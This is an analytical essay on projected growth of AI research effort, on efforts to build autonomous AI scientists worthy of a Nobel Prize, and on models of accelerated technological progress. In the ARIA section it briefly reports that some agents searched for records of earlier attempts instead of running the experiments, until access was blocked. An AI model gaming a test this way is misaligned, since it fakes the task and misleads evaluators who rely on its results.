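| Year | Human effort | AI effort at 5× | Growth of total | AI effort at 25× | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 4.8% | 1 | 5.0% |
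| 1 | 104 | 5 | 7.9% | 25 | 28% |
| 2 | 108 | 25 | 22% | 625 | 468% |
| 3 | 112 | 125 | 78% | 15,625 | 2,047% |
| 4 | 117 | 625 | 212% | 390,625 | 2,383% |

In the year up to year 0, total research effort grew by about 5% whether AI effort was growing fivefold or 25-fold a year, only one percentage point more than with people alone. An observer could not have used the total to tell the two rates apart, or to tell either from a year of strong university hiring. AI effort then matches human effort after about 17 months at 25-fold growth and about 35 months at fivefold growth.

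Nobody has a good measurement of the starting point, but the date of parity is not very sensitive to it. If AI systems contributed 0.1% of human effort in year 0 instead of 1%, parity would come about nine months later at the faster rate and 18 months later at the slower one. This assumes that AI effort keeps growing at the same rate until parity.

### Better tools for people

The comparison leaves out the better computers, software and instruments that human researchers get every year. Counting effective researchers does not correct this, because the count depends on what laboratories spend and does not adjust for the same money buying a better computer each year.

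Correcting for this would not bring the two growth rates close together, because tools speed up only part of a researcher's work. If a biologist spends 30% of her week on calculations and a new computer makes them instantaneous, she gets about 1.4 times as much done, and an even faster computer would not help further. Unlike a second computer for the biologist, an additional chip used to run AI researchers can add another researcher straight away.

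The objection applies more strongly to the other half of the argument, the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If tools had made each researcher 3% more productive every year, human effort would have grown by about 7% a year instead of 4%, and the ratio of 82 would drop to 47. Because the recorded rate of technological progress would be unchanged, the extra effort would mean that ideas have been getting harder to find more quickly than economists thought. With a lambda of 0.75, the depletion effect (beta) for the United States would rise from 2.4 to about 3.8. A calculation that counts computing as part of AI effort should use this higher beta, which means a given increase in AI effort produces less progress.

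When a research tool is itself an AI system, the whole gain from using it counts as AI research effort under the definition of parity, even if a person chose the problem and checked the answer. The same gain must not also be counted as an improvement in people's tools.

### Copies, talent and test scores

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that their estimate is too low, because AI developers can build smarter systems instead of running more copies, and one much better researcher may be worth more than a crowd. They use the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. They add that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

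The game also shows how counting copies can overstate AI research effort. Suppose a problem is so hard that one copy of a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it. If their attempts are independent, a thousand copies have a 63% chance between them. If they all go wrong in the same way, the thousand do hardly better than one, and if the problem is beyond the system, no number of copies will help. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips now going into data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That estimate is of how many agents could run, and is little help in judging how many scientists they could replace. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, even millions of capable virtual researchers would face limits on how much of the work they could do in parallel.

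MacAskill and Moorhouse can answer that developers will choose whichever mix of quantity and talent works best, so research effort will grow at least as fast as the number of copies. That answer works once AI systems can do research about as well as people. Below that level, copies of a system with a serious gap in its abilities may add almost nothing. The 25-fold figure is therefore better read as how fast AI research effort would grow around parity with people, not as an estimate of how fast it is growing today.

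Test scores do not reliably show how far away that point is. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

That index combines results from many benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They caution that benchmarks are often unrealistic, that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that no single number fully describes what a system can do. Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicted and worse on one that uses images.

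Benchmarks may also rank models correctly but misstate how far apart they are, and converting test scores into numbers of researchers requires knowing those distances. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Six of the ten benchmarks that hold the scale together showed signs that models had seen their questions during training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but one version of the price index then fell by 32% a year instead of 59%.

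### What newer evidence does to the 25-fold figure

MacAskill and Moorhouse took their inputs from evidence available in early 2025. Later research has revised all of those inputs, in different directions.

Training algorithms seem to have improved faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computation adds, since models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in the amount of computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. By their central estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate. The estimate is ninefold when they consider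 only the models with the best algorithms at each date.

The central estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. It depends heavily on the model family, with a fourfold yearly gain for Llama 2 and a 20-fold gain for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Taken at face value, a sixfold gain would double the 25-fold figure to 50-fold. With the less favourable exchange rate from the footnote, it would raise the eightfold figure to about 11-fold.

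The evidence on prices mostly suggests that a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Token prices alone can mislead because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves but a model uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Among models that offered the best value when released, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on difficult science questions and nearly 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for a software engineering benchmark was also a fivefold fall, but the data were too sparse to rule out no change.

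These figures are close to the tenfold fall that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, but prices also fall for reasons other than efficiency. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the growth of computing power counts those hardware gains twice, once in the lower price and again in the larger supply of computing. Some also comes from companies cutting their profit margins to compete, which lowers prices without letting their chips run more copies.

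Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers cannot charge much more than cost. They also divided out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining gain, from better software, was about threefold a year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, this means the number of copies grows 7.5-fold a year. But on the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The threefold figure may therefore be too low for the capable systems that research needs.

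Zhu's index falls more slowly than any of these. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as many tokens each year. All of the decline came in 2025, with no clear change in the first seven months of 2026. Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages across the whole market, while most other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data that were above the median capability of January 2025 became only about 1.6 times cheaper a year.

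List prices are weak evidence of efficiency, because a company may sell below cost to win customers or well above it when demand is high. Zhu's results matter more to a university that has to rent its AI researchers than to a company that owns the chips.

The cost of a completed task is more useful than the price of a token to someone who needs finished work. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, an estimate that covers different models, reasoning settings and token limits. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost per completed task, but says the data cannot test Epoch AI's estimate. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch AI's trend.

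Computing power has grown faster than the 2.5-fold rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its November 2026 index also accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which often limit AI agents more than raw calculating speed does. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may therefore explain part of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software.

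The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as MacAskill and Moorhouse had them.

| Input | Early 2025 value | Newer estimate | Resulting yearly growth in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | 3× | 6× | 50×, or 11× at the less favourable exchange rate |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 10× | 5× to 10× | 12.5× to 25× |
| Software gains alone | 10× | 3× | 7.5× |
| List price per token at constant capability | 10× | 1.7× | 4× |
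| Cost per completed task | 10× | 13× | 33× |
| Total computing power | 2.5× | 3.3× | 33× |
| Capacity for running agents | 2.5× | 4.6× | 46× |

The most consistent method multiplies the gain from software alone, about threefold a year, by the 3.3-fold growth of computing power, because the two don't overlap. This gives about tenfold growth a year. Using Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in cost per task instead of the software gain, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, gives about 30-fold, though that still includes any fall in profit margins. So 25-fold growth remains possible but is towards the top of the range. At tenfold growth, AI effort would still double every 110 days, and parity in the example above would take about two years instead of 17 months.

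### Rising costs at the frontier

All these estimates are for a fixed level of capability, but laboratories usually want the best system available, and the best systems have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the difficult science questions coincided with higher spending.

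This changes how many AI researchers a company can run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. If the cost of a task on the best available system rises threefold a year, a company whose budget grows that fast can pay for only a third more tasks each year. If the cost rises 18-fold, it can pay for less than a quarter as many. The tasks may be harder and the results better, but the number of AI researchers using the best system would not be growing anywhere near 25-fold.

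Ord raises the same concern about the increasing length of tasks AI agents can complete. Over seven years, models became about 4,000 times larger and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Large efficiency gains offset some of this growth, but he thinks it plausible that the cost of peak performance has been rising exponentially. If agents managed tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they would get no cheaper relative to people doing the same work. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the high costs may be temporary.

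Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the concern by counting only tasks that an agent completed for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. Under that limit, the length of tasks agents could complete grew just as fast. This suggests that rising costs have not slowed the progress measured so far. But the few longest tasks that agents complete are probably the cheap ones, so the result doesn't show what the tasks they still fail would cost.

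## The challenge to build an AI scientist worthy of a Nobel Prize

Counting copies shows how much research AI systems might do, but they can also be judged by what they discover and how much of the work they do without people. An AI scientist is a system that forms hypotheses, plans and runs tests, interprets the results and reports them with little human direction. Since 2016, a group of researchers has been urging colleagues to build one good enough to earn a Nobel Prize.

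### One challenge under several names

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, first proposed the challenge. *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016) called for a system that could make a prizeworthy discovery in the biomedical sciences. He wrote that human cognitive limits had kept biomedical research at the level of a cottage industry, and that a machine might be able to work through every possible hypothesis. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) extended the aim to science in general, though most of its examples still come from biology. Kitano wants AI scientists that work autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050.

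The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, appears to have its own challenge. In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Cristianini (2024) quotes the institute's scientists as calling for AI systems "capable of making Nobel quality scientific discoveries". These systems should be highly autonomous and at least as good as the best human scientists by 2050.

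The two challenges have the same founders. Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives the history in AFOSR's *AI for Humanity* (2023), the programme for a US Air Force webinar. A 2020 workshop at the Institute took up Kitano's question and formulated the "AI Scientist Grand Challenge". Kitano chaired it with Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, and Ross King, who built the first robot scientists. That October, Ayodeji Coker of the US Office of Naval Research Global gave a talk on a "Nobel Turing Initiative". The announcement of his talk, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), has nearly the same wording as the Institute's challenge. Coker's office also gave the Institute a grant that helped pay for Kitano's 2021 paper.

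The versions differ in how much human help they allow. Coker's allows AI scientists to collaborate with people. *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which King, Kitano and colleagues wrote after a workshop in October 2023, says that science worthy of a Nobel Prize can be "fully automated" by 2050.

### What would count as success

Kitano's first goal is a machine that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes discoveries at scale. The second is for the machine to choose its topics strategically and explain to people why a discovery matters, how it reached the result and what might follow from it. Earlier automated laboratories had worked towards carrying out research autonomously, but people had always chosen their topics.

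The prize is only a symbol of the level he has in mind. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries, which is sensible because a machine that tests millions of ideas may hit on one important result by luck. He expects some of the machines' discoveries to reach Nobel level, but he does not expect machines to make every major discovery.

Kitano leaves open whether a successful machine would pass the Feigenbaum test, a variation on the Turing test. In Alan Turing's version, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. In computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's version, the machine has to match an expert in a conversation about a specialist field. Kitano imagines an AI scientist that publishes under an invented name. He points to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met him. In practice, Kitano would consider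 the challenge met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human.

The Feigenbaum test is weaker than the demand for a flow of discoveries, because language models already write fluent scientific prose, and imitating a scientist is much easier than making a convincing discovery. Kitano also hopes that machines will develop an "alternative form" of science, free of human habits. A machine that did so might fail the Feigenbaum test because it worked so differently from people.

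How important a discovery has to be is harder to define. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, said that it should be useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding (*Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Scientific American, reprinted from an October 2025 *Nature* article). AlphaFold met all three criteria well enough that two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 chemistry prize. But people chose the problem and built the system to solve it, so AlphaFold does not meet the challenge.

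### The case for testing everything

Scientists usually work on whatever they think is most likely to lead to something important. Kitano wants machines to generate and test as many hypotheses as they can, without first judging which ones matter. Some results would turn out to be major discoveries, and others steps towards one.

Kitano's main argument is that people cannot see far enough ahead. If a great discovery depends on three earlier results that are all dull in themselves, researchers who always choose the most promising project will never obtain the first. He cites the gene-editing method CRISPR–Cas9 as a breakthrough that combined basic research from seemingly distant fields. He also describes how a trainee in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical by mistake and got a thin film, which Shirakawa noticed and worked to improve, leading to plastics that conduct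 electricity. A machine could try such extreme conditions on purpose.

Another of Kitano's examples fits his argument less well. Shinya Yamanaka searched databases for candidate proteins, then narrowed them down in experiments to four that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. The search was systematic, but Yamanaka chose the goal because its importance was obvious. The same is true of the cases Cristianini gives in defence of machine screening. The discoveries of the malaria drug artemisinin and the antibacterial drug prontosil both led to Nobel Prizes. Researchers found these drugs by screening many candidates, but they had first decided which diseases were worth treating.

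Kitano expects critics to say that brute force is too inefficient, and he answers with the history of games. Brute force mastered chess, which early AI researchers had thought impossible. In the board game Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and beat the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games, and beat AlphaGo.

But Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for any computer to try. AlphaGo Zero played against itself until it could judge which positions were promising, and then searched mainly among those. It could learn this because every game had a clear winner. A scientific result comes with no such score, and Kitano himself says its importance may not show until other discoveries have followed. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore better evidence for replacing human judgement with a machine's than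 for doing without judgement.

### Three ways in which science differs from Go

Kitano himself names three differences between science and games, and believes researchers can manage all of them.

There are infinitely many possible hypotheses, whereas a game has a finite number of positions. Kitano proposes starting with hypotheses of one form, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. Machines would begin close to existing knowledge and move outwards, building explanations of complex processes from simpler ones.

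This makes the search manageable at first, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. King is building a robot scientist called Genesis to study yeast. In the programme of OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2024), he expects it to run 1,000 cycles of experiments a day once it is fully working. If each cycle tested one combination, Genesis would need about 49 years to test all the pairs and nearly 100,000 years to test all the groups of three. Kitano accepts that resources are limited and calls for research into how to sample the possibilities. But choosing a sampling rule and deciding to begin with molecular mechanisms are both judgements about where to look. Kitano's answer makes the search broader and less dependent on human taste, but not exhaustive.

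Scientific knowledge is also unreliable, unlike the state of a Go board, because published papers contain errors, gaps and sometimes fabrications. Kitano proposes that the machine keep many internally consistent versions of what is known. When new data contradict an earlier claim, the machine splits its knowledge into two versions. If both claims turn out to be true under different conditions, it merges the versions again. If an experiment refutes one claim, it drops the version containing that claim.

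This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, though 20 independent conflicts would produce about a million versions if the machine kept every combination. It helps less with an error that nobody has contradicted. Language models also add false claims of their own. In an essay for the University of Cambridge, King writes that "hallucinations are hypotheses", because experiments will show which of them are true. He is right in principle, but ruling out each false hypothesis takes an experiment.

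The remaining difference is that testing a scientific idea is slow and expensive, while a computer can score a finished game of Go instantly. Kitano says that experiments will set the pace of the whole project, and he proposes automating them and making them smaller. He cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that commercially available robots could have carried out 86–89% of the experimental protocols. But if robots can do 88% of protocols, and the ones they can't do are spread randomly across studies, they could do every protocol in only about half of the studies that need five different ones.

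Kitano also mentions a robot that found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations. Here too, progress came from choosing experiments well. The robot used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses which conditions to try next based on the results so far, and did not test every combination.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that automation will be enough. In mathematics, checking a candidate solution takes very little time or money, so a program can generate many candidates and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result often settles only part of the question. Robots can reduce the labour of testing, but the results would still often be ambiguous.

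### What robot scientists have found

King began trying to automate research in the late 1990s. As he recounts in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), his group showed in 2004 that a machine could do each step of an investigation separately, but the machine had not discovered anything new. In 2009 the group presented Adam, a large system of laboratory robots and AI software that could carry out the whole cycle of investigation.

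Adam worked on orphan enzymes in yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes produced the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes, chose experiments to test them and ran the experiments, and King's group confirmed the results by hand. The findings were new, but not important enough for a Nobel Prize.

King's next robot, Eve, searched existing compounds for treatments for neglected diseases. It found that a compound developed to fight cancer by stopping blood vessel growth was also effective against malaria. King told Robohub that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science". Kitano calls both robots highly automated but not autonomous, because people had specified the problem and the procedure in detail.

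King counts around 100 AI scientists in the world now. At the 2024 workshop, he said that most of them were built to improve a product rather than a theory, and had not been conclusively shown to be faster or cheaper than people. He hoped Genesis would be 100 times as efficient as human scientists.

A newer version of Eve automates more of the intellectual work. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, announced in September that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had added large language models and automated reasoning. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the system first searched about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology for logical rules. It combined these rules with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells to produce 1,933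 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments that the laboratory could carry out and translated them into instructions for the robots.

The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids for testing. Among other results, the system found that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The machine wrote the hypotheses, but people also chose the organism, set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work. Antena 3's *Cercetătorii suedezi au creat un „om de știință artificial* quotes King as saying that people will remain essential for setting priorities. That is hard to reconcile with a challenge in which the machine is supposed to choose its own topics.

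### ARIA pays for a trial

Claims of autonomy would be easier to judge if researchers had to declare what people had contributed. The *AI Scientist Call* (October 2025) from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, required a working system that could carry a project from hypothesis to written report, and the report had to state everything that people had done. ARIA offered up to £500,000 for projects of at most nine months. Each team had to propose a problem it was confident its system could solve and a harder one it might not.

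ARIA received 245 applications, more than for any earlier call, and doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million. ARIA's *AI in Science* lists the 12 projects the agency chose, all of which are still active. One team is looking for Alzheimer's treatments, another is trying to improve display materials, and others are working on batteries and cancer vaccines. People still choose the broad problem, so even complete success would leave part of Kitano's challenge unmet.

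In Decoding Science's *On AI Scientists with ARIA’s Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha*, Chadha says he would be impressed if an AI scientist made real progress on one of ARIA's own problems sooner than a human-led team could. One such problem, which biologists have tried to solve for decades, is how to get genetic material into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Chadha would also take it as a strong sign if a system could connect two substantial fields, because most current systems are very narrow.

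ARIA has published results from its own test of a common criticism of language models, that they can only recombine what people have already written. Its staff invented five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike those of the real world, and built a system called Albert to investigate them. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment on simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours.

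ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) reports that newer models did much better than those from six months earlier. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

The scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three attempts and did not penalise false laws, so a model could gain by guessing. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, and ARIA had to block their access. Even so, the models found laws they could not have remembered from their training, which is evidence against the view that they only repeat what they have read. But the virtual worlds are much closer to Go than to a laboratory, because their instruments give clear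 results and an experiment takes almost no time. These worlds therefore leave out two of the three difficulties Kitano describes.

### Forecasts and the million machines

King told Scientific American that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was "if it will take 50 years or 10". Counting from 2025, that means between 2035 and 2075, and the challenge's deadline falls well within that range. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a prizeworthy discovery by 2030 at the latest. Both men build such systems, so they know the subject well but have reasons to be hopeful.

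King told Robohub in April 2026 that around the time of the pandemic he had thought the chances of meeting the target were falling. He said large language models had since made success much more likely, though he doubted they would be enough on their own. They can produce ideas within a narrow area, he said, often better than people can, but they miss deep connections like the one Einstein saw between space and time.

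These forecasts reflect a disagreement about what great science is. King thinks scientific ability is a continuum from the average researcher to Newton and Einstein, just as chess ability is from the beginner to the grandmaster. If so, machines that keep improving will eventually reach the top. The *WASF detailed schedule* (2023), from the Swedish research programme WASP, raised for discussion the opposite view, held by philosophers such as Thomas Kuhn, that prize-level science differs in kind from normal science. If that view is right, a machine could become excellent at ordinary research without getting any closer to a Nobel Prize.

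One large experiment gives the sceptics some support. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that researchers gave broad themes to 936 AI agents, which chose their own hypotheses and published 936 studies within 12 weeks. The agents' work scored higher for rigour than comparable human papers, but only 20% of it introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to make small variations on existing tests. Still, 20% of 936 is almost 190 studies with something new, so a low rate of novelty can still produce many new ideas.

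Other sceptics point to how rarely agents finish a whole project. In a study that Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI described to Scientific American, 57 agents completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but entire projects only 1% of the time. One would expect this if a project had 13 steps and each succeeded 70% of the time. In that case, raising the success rate of each step to 95% would raise that of the whole project to about 50%. The agents in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 1% probably understates what current systems can do.

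King says that if anyone builds such a machine, they can build "a million machines". The Nobel committees honour at most nine people a year in physics, chemistry and medicine, out of roughly ten million researchers in the world, so an ordinary researcher's chance is about one in a million per year. A million machines, each no better than an ordinary researcher, could be expected to do about one laureate's worth of work a year between them, provided they did not all pursue the same ideas. Numbers alone could then produce a continuous flow of great discoveries, even if no single machine were the equal of Einstein.

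If each machine were as good as a laureate, the effect would be far larger, but adding machines would cost more than copying software. King insists that AI scientists must test their ideas in real laboratories, so each additional machine needs robots, materials and space, or a share of a laboratory that others also want to use.

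## How much faster progress would become

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring more than a century of technological progress within a decade. This assumes that research needs only thinking, so that AI research effort can completely replace human research effort. The estimate leaves out the need for laboratories, which may turn out to limit AI scientists more than anything else.

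They illustrate this by imagining that the century after 1925 had run ten times as fast. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They define a century of progress as how much technology would improve in 100 years if the number of researchers kept growing at about 4% a year. In their model, that raises total factor productivity about 3.5-fold.

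### Why progress has a steady pace

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy compares technology to a staircase on which each step takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of inventors doubles every century, the world climbs one step a century, because the extra inventors exactly make up for the extra difficulty. If the number doubles every 50 years, the world climbs two steps a century. If it stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last.

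The steady pace of 1.25% a year in the idea production function arises in the same way. Effort that grows 4% a year raises the rate of progress by 3% a year (0.75 × 4%), and technology that improves 1.25% a year lowers it by the same amount (2.4 × 1.25%).

Technological progress tends to return to 1.25% a year. If technology improves faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress slows down. If it improves more slowly, effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress speeds up. Technology can therefore keep improving ten times as fast only if research effort keeps growing ten times as fast.

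### The 620-fold requirement

MacAskill and Moorhouse first work out how much effort it would take to make progress ten times as fast from the first day and keep it there for a decade.

Making progress ten times as fast requires a sudden jump in effort. Because of duplication, ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 5.6 times as fast, so a tenfold speedup takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many. After the jump, ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly as before, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up the pace. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by 29, which brings it to about 620 times its level before the jump (21.5 × 29).

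This figure is slightly too low, because 40% growth compounded once a year is only 8.6 times as fast as 4% growth, not ten times, judged by doubling times. With continuous compounding, the jump followed by 40% yearly growth gives about 89 years of progress. A full century would require 49% yearly growth after the jump and a total rise of nearly 1,200-fold.

A sudden 21.5-fold jump is also unrealistic. If effort rose 620-fold steadily, by 90% a year, most of the researchers would arrive too late to contribute much, and the decade would bring only about 72 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this problem and, using numerical methods, conclude that effort would have to grow by "around 100%" a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade.

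### Solving the smooth case

When effort grows at a constant rate, the equation has an exact solution. The solution is easiest to follow in terms of A^beta, which measures how many times as hard it has become to keep technology improving at its original rate. Both A and S start at 1, and technology initially improves by 1.25% a year.

Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by beta × A^beta gives a simple rule. Difficulty rises by 0.03 × S^0.75 a year, where 0.03 is 2.4 × 1.25%. Let n be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor of effort, so that n is 0.215 for growth of 24% a year and 1.609 for fivefold growth. Adding up the rise in difficulty over t years gives

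A^beta = 1 + (0.03 / (0.75 × n)) × (e^(0.75 × n × t) − 1)

On the ordinary path, where n is about 0.04, this reduces to e^(0.03t), so difficulty rises by about 3% a year and 20-fold in a century. Dividing the natural logarithm of A^beta by 0.03 converts any other result into years of ordinary progress.

With fivefold annual growth for ten years, the exponent is 0.75 × 1.609 × 10, or about 12.07, and e^12.07 is about 175,000. Multiplying that by 0.03/1.207 gives a difficulty of about 4,340. The natural logarithm of 4,340 is 8.38, and dividing that by 0.03 gives 279 years of progress.

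| Growth of effort per year | Total rise in effort over the decade | Rise in TFP | Years of progress in the decade | Time until a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5-fold | 1.13-fold | 10 | 100 years |
| 24% | 8.6-fold | 1.26-fold | 19 | 29 years |
| 40% | 29-fold | 1.4-fold | 29 | 20 years |
| 100% | 1,024-fold | 2.8-fold | 81 | 11 years |
| about 120% | 2,700-fold | 3.5-fold | 100 | 10 years |
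| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 7.8-fold | 164 | 7.6 years |
| 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 33-fold | 279 | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^10-fold | 250-fold | 440 | 4.1 years |
| 25-fold | 10^14-fold | 3,750-fold | 658 | 3.0 years |

A century of progress in a decade therefore requires research effort to rise about 2,700-fold, more than four times the 620-fold rise that MacAskill and Moorhouse start from. This makes little difference to their conclusion, because in their conservative scenario AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after parity and ends up ten million times as large. They add that growth about half as fast would still bring a century of progress, and this narrowly holds. If each doubling took twice as long, effort would rise about 3,200-fold and bring 103 years of progress. With the less favourable exchange rate between training and running costs, effort in their scenario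 would grow threefold a year and bring about 164 years of progress.

AI would not bring a century of progress in a decade if its own improvement slowed enough. With the hundredfold slowdown that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, AI effort would still grow by 24% a year, six times as fast as human effort. But a decade would bring only 19 years of progress at the usual rate, and a century of progress would take 29 years. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that larger training runs may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which is a reason to take a slowdown seriously.

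In these figures, AI effort starts at the size of the human research workforce. They leave out the human researchers' own work, which would add about three years of progress if AI effort grows 24% a year and almost nothing if it grows fivefold a year.

### Why the method of calculation matters

For fivefold growth, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that TFP rises about 50-fold and that the decade brings more than 300 years of progress. Solving the same equation exactly, with the same values of lambda and beta, gives a 33-fold rise and 279 years of progress.

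A calculation in yearly steps reproduces their figures almost exactly. If effort rises fivefold at the start of each year and technology then improves all year at the resulting rate, TFP rises 49-fold over the decade, equivalent to about 310 years of progress. This method counts researchers who arrive during a year as if they had worked all of it, and it ignores the increase in difficulty until the year ends. If effort rises at the end of each year instead, the result is about 270 years.

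The choice between yearly steps and smooth growth matters more when a result is close to the threshold. If effort doubles every year, yearly steps give about 93 years of progress and smooth growth gives 81. The 93-year figure fits the paper's claim that growth of around 100% a year would be enough.

In the exact solution, most of the progress would also come late in the decade. At 120% growth, the first five years bring 22 years of progress and the next five bring 78. By the end of the decade, technology improves about 19 times as fast as it did at the start. In the fivefold case, the first year brings less than two years of progress and the last brings about 40. Someone looking only at the first year or two after parity might reasonably conclude that AI had not changed much.

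### Which assumptions matter most

Beta affects how much technology would improve over the decade, but not how many years of ordinary progress that improvement represents. Bloom and colleagues estimate betas that range from 0.2 for chip density to 7.2 for corn yields. If beta were twice as high, a given rise in effort would improve technology half as much, measured as a logarithm, but a century of ordinary progress would also contain half as much improvement.

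Lambda doesn't cancel out. The table shows what happens if it differs from 0.75 and everything else stays the same.

| Lambda | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Years of progress if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920-fold | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 279 |
| 0.5 | 27,000-fold | 218 |
| 0.25 | 32 million-fold | 86 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study by Jones and Williams that provides some evidence that lambda is above 0.5. If it is, the conservative scenario easily produces a century of progress in a decade. If lambda is as low as 0.25, even a ten-million-fold rise in effort is too small to produce that much progress in a decade.

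The result also depends on how fast research would progress without AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers would keep growing at 4% a year, but the human population grows by only about 1% a year, and that rate is declining. If human research effort grew by 1% a year, the next century would bring only 57 years of progress at today's pace. AI could match that in a decade with only about a 250-fold rise in effort.

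Accounting for better research tools raises the requirement. If they mean that human effort has effectively been growing at about 7% a year, a century of progress in a decade would require a roughly 40,000-fold rise. The conservative scenario would then yield about 170 years of progress instead of 279, which is still well over a century.

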